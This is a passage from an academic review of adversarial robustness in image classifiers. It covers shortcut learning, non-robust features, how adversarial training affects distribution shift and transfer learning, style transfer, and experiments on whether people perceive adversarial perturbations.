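Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but it had learned location instead of shape, so it did no better than guessing once the shapes moved.

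A shortcut need not be fragile, since no faint change to the pixel values can move a star to another corner. Whether a small perturbation can reverse a feature is a separate matter from whether its link to the label survives new conditions:

| | Link survives new conditions | Link fails under new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Small perturbations cannot reverse it** | The shape of a cow | The grass behind a cow, which is missing on a beach |
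| **A small perturbation can reverse it** | The fine texture of a dog's nose | The faint noise pattern of one hospital's scanner |

The examples in the bottom row are illustrations, not measured cases, but shortcuts like the grass are well documented. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan, and then relied on that hospital's pneumonia rate. It did poorly on scans from new hospitals.

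Geirhos and colleagues say adversarial examples result at least partly from shortcut learning, and describe attacks as tests on worst-case data for a particular model. If an attack counts as a change of conditions, every non-robust feature is a shortcut by definition, because the attack breaks its link to the label. The table is informative only if "new conditions" excludes changes designed to fool the network.

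It helps to distinguish shifts that make features harder to read from shifts that leave a feature easy to read but change which labels it goes with. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls a feature "core" if its distribution within each class is the same in training and testing, and "spurious" if that distribution changes. Taken literally, this definition would make a cow's shape spurious in fog, because fog changes how the shape looks, although the shape still goes with the same label.

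### Superficial statistics

One of the six Distill comments argued that the 2019 hypothesis is a special case of a principle known from research on distribution shift. The principle is that models fail under new conditions because they rely on superficial statistics of their training data. In this view, an attack is the worst possible shift.

The comment drew on *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, in which Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs reduced to their finest detail. The pictures look blank to people unless that detail is amplified, yet a network assigned about 50% of them to the correct one of 1,000 classes.

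This is good evidence that natural photographs contain predictive patterns that people overlook. The experiment involved no attack and no earlier network, so neither leakage nor distillation can explain the result. The accuracy alone does not prove that the patterns are non-robust, although an attacker should be able to overwrite such faint patterns easily. Non-robust features are not confined to fine detail. Yin and colleagues found that a standard network was sensitive to added patterns at all but the coarsest scales, so they did not expect filtering out fine detail to stop attacks.

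The comment also argued that adversarial training only replaces some superficial statistics with others. As evidence, it said that adversarial training lowers accuracy under fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. However, Yin and colleagues give those figures for the most severe loss of contrast on CIFAR-10, not for fog, and take them from earlier work by Ford and colleagues. Their own measurements, averaged over five levels of severity, are less dramatic:

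| CIFAR-10 test images | Standard training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.26% | 87.25% | 96.93% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 72.63% | 94.63% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.25% | 77.00% | 95.26% |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.17% | 76.21% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 82.75% | 78.34% |
| Average of 15 kinds of damage | 77.28% | 80.95% | 86.13% |

Adversarial training hurt performance under fog but helped on average. By another common measure, which compares the two networks' error rates for each kind of damage before averaging, the adversarially trained network was about 8% worse. Yin and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail, which noise and blur spoil, and more on coarse patterns, which fog and contrast changes spoil. This explanation is incomplete, because when they trained a network on images with random noise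 that matched fog's mix of coarse and fine patterns, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%.

AutoAugment trains on a varied mixture of image transformations that its designers chose for ordinary accuracy. It gave the best average without lowering accuracy on unaltered images, so robustness to damaged images does not seem to require the loss of ordinary accuracy that adversarial training causes. The mixed results also complicate the argument of Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, that adversarial errors and errors on noisy images are manifestations of the same phenomenon. They expected robustness to attacks and to realistic damage to improve together, but here that happened for noise and not for fog.

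In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues agreed that models should withstand far more than small, norm-limited changes. They welcomed the fine-detail experiment as another case of networks using features that people cannot understand. But they disputed that the idea was already widely accepted for this kind of brittleness, since most researchers had seen sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would remove.

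The reply is fair, and a hypothesis can be a special case of a broader principle and still be true. But it leaves open whether non-robust features are superficial in the sense that matters to research on distribution shift, which is that they stop being predictive on data from other distributions.

### Adversarial training and backgrounds

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) found that adversarial training often makes networks more dependent on backgrounds, which are one kind of shortcut. If non-robust features were the main shortcuts, adversarial training should make networks less dependent on shortcuts, because it reduces their reliance on non-robust features.

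They explain this with a linear model that predicts a number from core features, which determine the answer, and spurious ones, which only correlate with it. For normally distributed data, the average loss under attack is

*c*₂σ² + (*c*₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²

where σ² is the model's mean squared error before the attack, ε is the budget and ‖θ‖ is the dual norm of the weights, as in Goh's formula. The constants are *c*₁ = √(2/π), about 0.80, and *c*₂ = 1 − *c*₁², about 0.36. The model can therefore reduce its loss by keeping its weights small as well as by predicting accurately.

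Suppose a spurious feature always equals a core feature in the training data. A model could put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each and make the same predictions. Under an L2 attack, splitting the weight reduces the L2 norm of the weights from 1 to 0.71, so the attack does less damage and adversarial training favours the split. Under an L-infinity attack, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 either way. The spurious feature then helps only if it varies on a larger scale. If its values were three times as large, for example, a weight of one-third on it alone would give the same predictions.

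Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on twenty adversarially trained ResNets, ten with L2 budgets and ten with L-infinity budgets. One test used ImageNet-9, which places objects on new backgrounds taken from other pictures of the same class or from random classes. Random backgrounds reduced accuracy by a relative 9.7% for a standard ResNet-50 and 18.9% for a ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 5. The absolute drop was larger than for standard networks in nine of the ten L2 networks but only five of the ten L-infinity networks.

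Another test used Waterbirds, a dataset that combines cut-out birds with land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the type of bird. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on this task, then compared accuracy on matching and mismatched images. All ten networks adversarially trained with L2 perturbations had a larger accuracy gap than the standard network of the same design, as did six of the ten trained with L-infinity perturbations.

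The adversarially trained networks were less accurate than standard networks on ordinary ImageNet images. Their accuracy was lower by roughly the same proportion on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar damage. The gap was proportionally larger on ObjectNet, which breaks the usual link between objects and their surroundings by showing household objects in unfamiliar settings and positions.

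These results show that adversarial training doesn't remove shortcuts in general, but the cause is less certain. The ResNet-50 with the 18.9% drop classified only 56.13% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, against 75.80% for the standard one. A network that recognises objects less well may rely on the background for that reason alone. A standard network with equally low accuracy would have been a better control. ObjectNet also changes rotation and viewpoint, so the extra losses on that dataset may not come from backgrounds.

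Moayeri and colleagues also planted a shortcut that made networks *more* robust. They tinted most CIFAR-10 images in five classes red and most images in the other five green, then trained ResNet-18s in the standard way. Accuracy under attack rose with the reliability of the tint, provided that the test images had the same tints. They present this as conflicting with the claim, for which they cite Ilyas and colleagues among others, that spurious features cause adversarial vulnerability.

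The conflict mostly disappears when fragile features are distinguished from shortcuts. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, so an attacker limited to that budget could not remove it. The tint is a shortcut, like the grass behind a cow, and the 2019 hypothesis predicts that relying on such a feature helps under attack. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the spurious features they studied may differ from the ones that make networks vulnerable.

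### Mixed results since 2025

More recent work suggests adversarial training can help or harm under shift, depending on the data. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature. They trained it on perturbed data and tested it on data where the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. When the spurious feature separated the classes more clearly than the core feature and the correlation in training was strong, both L2 and L-infinity perturbations increased the harm from the shift. L-infinity perturbations reduced the harm when the correlation was moderate, or when the core feature separated the classes more clearly. Their experiments used only artificial data, partly because it is hard to measure how clearly a feature separates the classes in real images.

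Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, studied a natural distribution shift. They trained networks on recordings that focus on individual birds and tested them on recordings from microphones left running in seven other places, with background noise and overlapping calls. Adversarial training raised the average score (a measure of precision, with a maximum of 1) from 0.38 to 0.41 for one architecture and from 0.38 to 0.42 for another. The gains tended to be larger where the shift was larger, though the rank correlation across the seven places was only 0.43 for the more effective version of the training.

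The improvement probably did not come from removing non-robust features. An attack half as large as the one used in training still eliminated nearly all of the networks' performance, so they must have remained very fragile. The method also perturbed the networks' weights during training, much as SAM does, and such perturbation can improve accuracy for other reasons.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* found that adversarial training mostly helped on artificially damaged images, but it also notes that a feature that is fragile under attack is not necessarily brittle under other changes. These experiments all compare whole training methods, which also alter how much a network uses shape, colour and background. None of them isolates the non-robust features and tests them under new conditions.

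*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) repeats the relabelling idea, but replaces adversarial perturbations with plausible counterfactuals, which are images changed towards a target class while still looking realistic. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images was 12% higher than with standard training. Training on adversarial perturbations was much less effective at reducing reliance on the background. A network can therefore learn something useful from wrongly labelled images in both cases, but what it learns depends on how the images were changed.

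### Photographs that mislead standard networks

Non-robust features may also mislead networks without any shift or attack. *Natural Jammers* examines unaltered photographs that an adversarially trained network classifies correctly and a standard one does not. Across 17 adversarially trained networks, including vision transformers, such photographs made up between 3.1% and 5.3% of the 50,000 ImageNet images tested.

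The paper proposes that non-robust features mislead the standard network on these photographs through "spectral-spatial locking", meaning that fine detail causes errors only when it lines up with a particular arrangement of the coarser content. Blurring or cropping breaks this alignment, which would explain why either can correct the answer.

To test this, the researchers combined the fine detail of a misleading photograph with the coarse content of one that both networks had classified correctly. If the detail were misleading by itself, the standard network should often have given the combined image the same wrong label. It did so in only 0.17% of cases, barely more than the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. When the researchers split a misleading photograph and recombined its own two parts, the wrong answer remained in 99.9% of cases, so the splitting itself did not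 cause the result.

The result counts against the idea that these photographs contain patterns that would mislead the network in any image. It is weaker evidence for locking, because the transplanted detail may have been too weak to override the coarse content of the photographs that received it. Those photographs were easy, and the standard network classified 85.1% of them correctly from their coarse content alone. Shifting the fine detail within the same photograph would test alignment more directly.

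Some of the misleading photographs may also reflect ordinary disagreement, because any two imperfect networks will each get some images right that the other gets wrong. The standard ResNet-50's average confidence was about 52% on the misleading photographs and 66% on those that only it got right, so many of the misleading ones may have been close calls. Groups of misleading photographs found with different architectures typically shared less than 15% of their combined images. Comparing two standard networks would show how much of the effect is related to non-robust features.

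### What "predictive" has to mean

Under the 2019 hypothesis, a feature must predict labels on new images from the same source as the training data, which Engstrom and colleagues call "new, unmodified inputs from the dataset". A feature can do this and still fail on images from a different setting, such as a beach or another hospital. The results on CIFAR-10.1 suggest that some non-robust features also predict labels on a separately collected set of similar photographs.

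Predicting the training labels is too weak a standard for a feature. Memorised noise and planted patterns can do that perfectly, but a network that relies on them has learned nothing about new photographs, which is the situation in World 1. Requiring a feature to survive every change, including attacks, would rule out all non-robust features and make the hypothesis false by definition.

One could reasonably require features to keep working with a new camera or in a new country. This intermediate requirement goes beyond what Ilyas and colleagues claimed, as does Li and colleagues' requirement that features be useful across learning paradigms, and the evidence that non-robust features meet it is mixed. The requirement matters most when judging how much accuracy a network loses by becoming robust. A network that will always work under its training conditions loses real accuracy when it gives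 up predictive but fragile features. If it will be used elsewhere, it might have lost some of that accuracy anyway.

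## How adversarially trained models perform on new tasks

Transfer learning, which is different from the transfer of attacks between networks, reuses a network trained on one task as the starting point for another. If the features hypothesis is right, adversarial training lowers accuracy on the original task because it stops a network from using predictive but fragile features. The remaining features should look more meaningful to people and might also be more useful on other tasks.

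The prediction about usefulness also assumes that fragile features are more specific to the original dataset than robust ones. Earlier research gave reason to expect the opposite. Standard networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually did better on new tasks too, so adversarial training, which lowers ImageNet accuracy, should have hurt performance on those tasks.

### Twelve new datasets

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained four sizes of ResNet on ImageNet, using either standard training or adversarial training with L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. They then reused the networks on 12 other datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of pets, food and cars. In fixed-feature transfer, they kept the features learned on ImageNet frozen and trained only a new last layer. In full fine-tuning, they continued training every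 layer. They used standard training on the new tasks and measured accuracy on unaltered images.

With fixed features, the best adversarially trained network for each of the 12 datasets was more accurate than the best standard network for that dataset. The median gain was 2.7 percentage points, and the largest was on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 60.08% to 81.16%. With full fine-tuning, the median gain was only 0.7 points. The adversarially trained network was ahead on nine datasets, tied on one and behind by at most 0.2 points on the other two.

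These gains depend on choosing the right budget for each dataset. The table gives fixed-feature results for a ResNet-50:

| Test images | Standard | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (the original task) | 75.80% | 75.59% | 73.16% | 62.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 83.78% | 91.10% | 94.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94% | 63.13% | 74.18% | 79.43% |
| Cars | 44.52% | 46.74% | 47.28% | 40.34% |
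| Food | 65.49% | 65.95% | 64.23% | 58.90% |
| Pets | 90.92% | 91.16% | 89.57% | 82.54% |

Outside CIFAR, much of the reported gain comes from the widest of the four networks. On food, its accuracy rose from 65.04% with standard training to 69.26% with a perturbation budget of 0.01, while the other three networks gained at most half a percentage point at any budget. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, a perturbation of size 0.01 changes each value by less than a hundredth of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Training against such tiny changes can hardly have removed many non-robust features. The standard and adversarially trained versions of the widest network were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, so the standard one may have transferred badly for a reason unrelated to robustness.

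### Why a small budget often does best

The best budget was between 1 and 3 for the two CIFAR datasets, but about a tenth of that for most of the others. Salman and colleagues suggest that datasets need smaller budgets when finer details separate their classes. Suppose a single pixel separates two classes, with a value of 0 in one and 0.5 in the other. A network trained to ignore any change of up to 3 cannot use that pixel, but one trained with a budget of 0.1 can. Distinguishing two models of car may depend on similarly small details, unlike distinguishing a truck from a frog.

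Image size also matters. CIFAR pictures are 32 pixels wide, and the researchers enlarged them to 224 pixels to suit networks trained on ImageNet. Each original pixel then covers about 49 pixels, so enlarging multiplies the L2 distance between any two pictures by about seven. A budget of 3 on the enlarged pictures corresponds to about 0.43 on the originals.

To test this explanation, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every dataset to 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The best budget for a ResNet-50 with fixed features was then at least 1 on all 12 datasets. On pets, a budget of 3 had lowered accuracy by eight points at full resolution but raised it by 15 points on the shrunken images, from 53.98% to 69.43%.

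The result fits their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. Adversarially trained networks often perform better on blurry images, and small pictures become blurry when enlarged. The large gains on CIFAR may therefore be due more to low resolution than to the task being new.

The same doubt applies to *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues, 2020). The researchers used six target datasets of small images, which they had to enlarge: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). They fine-tuned ResNet-50s on between 100 and 25,600 images, usually retraining only the last few blocks of layers. The network adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3 beat the standard one on all six datasets. Its lead was largest with few training images, and on SVHN and KMNIST, which look least like ImageNet.

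Utrera and colleagues recommend a smaller budget for CIFAR than for their other datasets. This need not contradict Salman and colleagues, because the recommendation comes from comparing L-infinity budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. Even the smaller one allows changes with an L2 length of about 6, more than any L2 budget that Salman and colleagues tried. Both groups also mention an earlier study by Shafahi and colleagues, in which a standard ImageNet network transferred better than adversarially trained ones. Utrera and colleagues attribute that result to the study's L-infinity budget, which is doubtful because Salman and colleagues found gains on CIFAR at every L-infinity budget they tried.

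### Shape and regularisation as explanations

Utrera and colleagues think that adversarial training helps on new tasks because it makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture. They tested their networks on Stylized ImageNet, whose images keep the objects' shapes but have the textures of paintings. The adversarially trained network classified 20.1% of them correctly, compared with 11.4% for the standard one. But Salman and colleagues found that networks trained on Stylized ImageNet transferred less well than adversarially trained ones on every dataset they compared. Ignoring texture therefore seems not to be enough to match adversarial training, although training on such unusual images may also have hurt transfer.

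Another possibility is that adversarial training works as regularisation, restricting what a network can learn whether or not the features it loses are fragile. Utrera and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained a network on images with random noise instead of attacks, with the same L2 limit of 3. It transferred better than the standard network but less well than the adversarially trained one. Random noise of that size moves an ImageNet picture by only about 0.008 along any one chosen direction, whereas an attacker can move it by the full 3. The noise therefore does much less to stop a network from using features that only a deliberate change can reverse.

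Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, argue that regularisation is a more basic explanation than robustness for how well a network transfers. They point out that robustness and transfer can depend on how the network behaves on different inputs. If natural images lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible images, an attack can move an image off that surface, while a new task tests the network only on images that lie on it. A network could then become more or less robust without any change in how well it transfers.

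One set of experiments varied the strength of several kinds of regularisation. When the regularisation controlled the size of the last layer's weights, robustness and transfer had a correlation of about −0.9. Blurring or shrinking the ImageNet training images also improved transfer to CIFAR-10 while reducing robustness, which supports the explanation based on resolution.

However, a network can score well on Xu and colleagues' main measure of transfer just by getting worse at the original task. The measure takes accuracy on the new task minus accuracy on the original task, then subtracts the same difference for a standard network. The ResNet-50 with a budget of 3 scores +4.6 on pets, which counts as better transfer than the standard network, because its accuracy is 13 points lower than the standard network's on ImageNet and only eight points lower on pets. Xu and colleagues also report ordinary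 accuracy, and in some cases simple regularisation beat both standard and adversarial training by that measure too. This shows that other methods can match the benefit of adversarial training, but not that regularisation explains all of it.

### Turning representations back into pictures

There is also visual evidence that adversarial training changes what a network learns. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same search that produced the robustified dataset. It adjusts one image until a network's last hidden layer responds to it as it does to a second image. Again, the adjusted image resembled the second only if the network was adversarially trained.

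When the researchers limited how far the image could differ from the starting image, they could still closely match the standard network's response with small changes. A close match to the adversarially trained network's response required much larger changes than those used in its training. The method also produced recognisable pictures of objects from classes absent from the training data, so the representation captured more than the features needed for the original labels.

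Researchers could adjust an image to increase a single number in a network's last hidden layer. This added recognisable patterns, such as stripes, when the network was adversarially trained. The results from a standard network usually looked meaningless unless the researchers added constraints that favour natural-looking images.

This is good evidence that robust representations depend on visible content, but weaker evidence that standard ones don't. Many different images can produce nearly the same response in a standard network, and the search finds one close to its starting image. The response to a real photograph may still contain plenty of information about the objects in it. Robust representations also have practical benefits. Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, trained a simple generator to rebuild images from robust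 representations, and it was more accurate than one trained on standard representations. They used the approach to improve image denoising and the detection of unusual images.

### Style transfer and the robustness of single layers

Neural style transfer repaints one picture, such as a photograph, in the style of another, such as a painting. It adjusts an image until the features a classifier computes from it match those of the photograph and the correlations between those features match those of the painting. It works well with VGG, an older family of networks, but poorly with standard ResNets.

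In *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, a Distill comment, Nakano (2019) suspected that non-robust features were why style transfer produced worse pictures with a ResNet-50 than with VGG. Of the five architectures that Ilyas and colleagues trained on a ResNet-50's perturbations, VGG had learned the least from them. If a network uses features that people cannot see, matching those features may not produce a picture that looks right. When Nakano replaced the standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one and changed nothing else, the pictures improved dramatically and looked about as good as VGG's, though with more visible artefacts.

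But VGG is only slightly more robust than a standard ResNet, and AlexNet, which had a reputation for poor style transfer, is more robust than VGG. Nakano therefore suggested that robustness may be sufficient for good style transfer but not necessary.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues found that AlexNet does work if the method uses its early layers. They also found that the choice of network matters mainly for matching the style, so they measured the robustness of the individual layers used for that. For a layer *f*, they calculated

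R(*f*) = E[max over *x*′ of ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*₁)‖₂] / E[‖*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₂)‖₂]

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are random images and *x*′ is any image within a small distance of *x*₁. The top line is how far an attack can move the layer's output, and the bottom line is the typical distance between the outputs for two unrelated images. If an attack moves the output by 2 and unrelated images are 10 apart, R is 0.2. Lower values mean a more robust layer.

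The first few layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. When the researchers matched style with one layer at a time, style transfer worked with the early layers of VGG and AlexNet and failed with the later, less robust ones. The adversarially trained ResNet was robust throughout, and even its last layer transferred some style. This answers much of Nakano's doubt, but early and late layers also differ in other ways, such as the size of the image area each unit responds to.

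Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, found a different cause in ResNets' residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In deep layers, these connections let a few very large values dominate, so style transfer copies a few patterns from the painting and neglects the rest. Removing the connections greatly improved the pictures. So did applying a smoothing function to the features, with no adversarial training. In a survey of online workers, 83.0% preferred the smoothed ResNet's pictures to the ordinary one's, and 66.7% preferred them to VGG's.

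The same was true of networks with random weights. VGG gave good results, but the ResNet did so only after smoothing. Learned non-robust features cannot explain the ResNet's initial failure, because these networks had not learned from any data. Random layers could still differ in R, so measuring R before and after smoothing would help show whether the two explanations are connected.

### Transformers and large pretrained models

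The 2020 studies used only convolutional networks. More recent work on transformers and larger models mostly tests whether robustness carries over to a new task, rather than whether ordinary accuracy improves.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranks pretrained networks after adversarial fine-tuning. For ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, the adversarially pretrained version ranked higher than the standard one with both fine-tuning methods. For ViT-B, a vision transformer, it ranked slightly higher with one method and far lower with the other, so adversarial pretraining does not always help transformers. But *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) found that adversarially fine-tuning a standard network could fail almost completely, in extreme cases leaving accuracy on unaltered images below 5%.

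*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives a theoretical case in which robustness carries over to new tasks. It studies simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. Adversarial pretraining on many tasks made them as robust as possible on new ones, while standard pretraining did not, even with unlimited data. Adversarial pretraining could still lower ordinary accuracy, however much data was available.

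Large adversarially trained models also still lose accuracy on the original task. In *VanillaBench* (2026), networks built to withstand L-infinity changes of 4/255 scored between 50% and 84% on unaltered ImageNet images, compared with 93.58% for the best standard model. Differences in architecture account for some of that gap.

### What transfer reveals about the discarded features

A gain on a new task shows that the features kept by adversarial training are useful there, but the discarded ones may have been useful too. With a budget of 3, the ResNet-50 lost eight points on pets and nearly seven on food, which suggests that some fragile features learned on ImageNet also help to distinguish breeds and dishes. Standard networks carry fragile features over to new tasks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared ResNets trained with and without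 labels, and found that the networks most vulnerable on ImageNet also tended to be the most vulnerable on new tasks when only the last layer was retrained.

Fine-tuning the whole network reveals less, because the network can learn new non-robust features from the new dataset. A more direct test would be to train a network on ImageNet pictures with shifted labels, so that it learns mainly non-robust features, then freeze it and train a new last layer on pictures of pets or food. Higher accuracy than an untrained network achieves would show that non-robust features are useful beyond the dataset they came from.

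## Whether people perceive these features, and robustness as a human prior

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The "thus" does not follow from their definitions, which involve a perturbation budget but not people. An attacker might be able to reverse a feature that people see and use, so finding out to what extent people ignore non-robust features requires experiments with people.

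### Faint perturbations and human choices

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flickering patterns. People then pressed a button to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The researchers had perturbed some photographs towards the wrong answer by attacking ten convolutional networks at once. They added a blurring step to some of the networks to imitate the eye. The perturbations had an L-infinity budget of 32/255, which was large enough for people to notice the changes.

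As a control, they added the same perturbations upside down. People made more mistakes when the perturbations were the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which seems to describe the same data, reports a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference.

A perturbation could cause mistakes just by hiding part of an animal, so Elsayed and colleagues also ran a test in which neither answer was correct. They perturbed a photograph of, say, an aeroplane towards "dog" and asked people whether it showed a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of classes tested, people chose the target class significantly more than half the time.

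These perturbations generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. Veerabadran and colleagues later measured this with images of cats and dogs and found error rates of 13.5% with the perturbations and 8.9% with the control. The gap could come from details that the perturbations hid.

Their main experiments had no time limit and used smaller L-infinity budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255. People saw two versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class, even if the photograph showed something else. For example, they might have to pick the more cat-like of two pictures of an omelette. Guessing would match the networks' prediction 50% of the time:

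| The two versions | Participants | Choices that matched the prediction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed towards and away from the photograph's own class | 389 | 53–55% |
| Perturbed towards another class, and the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55–57% |
| Perturbed towards two different other classes | 389 | 55–57% |

At the smallest perturbation budget, people in the last experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time.

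The effect on people is small but reliable, so they don't entirely ignore adversarial perturbations, but this doesn't show that they perceive non-robust features. Both versions show the same omelette, so the visible content favours neither, much as it doesn't help predict the labels in the randomly relabelled dataset. A perturbation towards "cat" may still contain traces of robust cat features, such as faint outlines, and these could be enough to influence people's choice. People also found perturbations from a self-attention network (the type that includes vision transformers) more convincing than those from a convolutional one, and they tended to prefer perturbations with stronger edges. When asked to classify a single picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

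### Guessing a network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can work out why a network gives a strange answer in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments. In most of them, participants guessed which label a network had given to a picture. Five experiments used synthetic patterns that networks confidently classify as objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". The others used handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and 3D objects with misleading textures. Depending on the experiment, 81% to 98% of people agreed with the network more often than chance.

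Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this figure can be high even when people usually disagree with the network. In the experiments with 48 labels, two matches in 48 pictures were enough to count as above chance. By the same method, about 45% of blindfolded people would have counted as agreeing. They recalculated the results as average agreement:

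| Pictures and choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static, eight pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
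| Photographs with a patch of noise, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

In one of their own experiments, Dujmović and colleagues asked people to choose among four labels for ten of the synthetic patterns. People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the three other labels were random. Agreement fell to 28.5% when the other labels also matched the picture's obvious features, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For an orange curve that the network classified as a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. With newly generated patterns that looked like static, agreement was at chance.

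Neither paper provides much evidence about the features hypothesis, because most of these pictures were not slightly altered photographs, and the patches and textures are plainly visible. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They suggested that this might be due to the limits of eyes and screens rather than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that networks also rely on features that people can see but disregard, since some attacks work by changing an image's colours or an object's pose. Both explanations are compatible with the hypothesis, which requires only that people do not use the features.

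### Perturbations made with robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared the effects of perturbations from standard and adversarially trained networks. Their 119 participants saw ImageNet photographs for 200 milliseconds each and chose among nine answers, such as dog, bird and insect. The researchers focused on L2 budgets of up to 30. A perturbation of size 30, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about 20/255 and is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs.

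Perturbations from a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a budget of 3 made people give the wrong class about 90% of the time. Random noise of the same size does not stop people from recognising a photograph, and perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 had little effect. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected by chance. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a similar robust network.

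This is strong evidence that adversarially trained networks rely on features that people also use, which fits the recognisable images produced from such networks. It also shows that people are vulnerable to well-chosen small changes. With a budget of 30, some features that people rely on might well count as non-robust under the 2019 definitions, so "non-robust" can't simply mean "invisible to people".

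Gaziv and colleagues found that a standard network's perturbations could not steer people towards a chosen class, whereas Veerabadran and colleagues found a slight effect. Their methods may explain the difference. Gaziv and colleagues had people choose among nine classes, which is a coarse measure. Veerabadran and colleagues had them compare two versions of one photograph, which can reveal a preference of only a few percentage points. They also attacked several networks at once, which favours patterns that many networks share.

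### The budget as a human preference

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". They argue that people set the perturbation budget by deciding which images should count as the same. Without that decision, there is no basis for treating non-robust predictive features as worse than robust ones. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so developers have to add any preference for robust features.

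On this view, adversarial training acts as a prior, a preference that the developer builds in rather than one the network learns from the data. In the Gaussian model, adversarial training blends the data's measure of distance with the attacker's.

The features in the robustified dataset came from an adversarially trained network, so the dataset is only an apparent counterexample. It shows that a preference for robust features can enter through the data instead of the training procedure.

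More data has also improved robustness. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks, was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. It still used adversarial training, so the extra data helped the network satisfy the preference but did not replace it. Some evidence suggests that training without this preference can also improve robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that self-supervised learning, as well as adversarial fine-tuning, can make networks much better at classifying photographs partly covered by geometric patterns, but this is a different test from small, norm-limited attacks.

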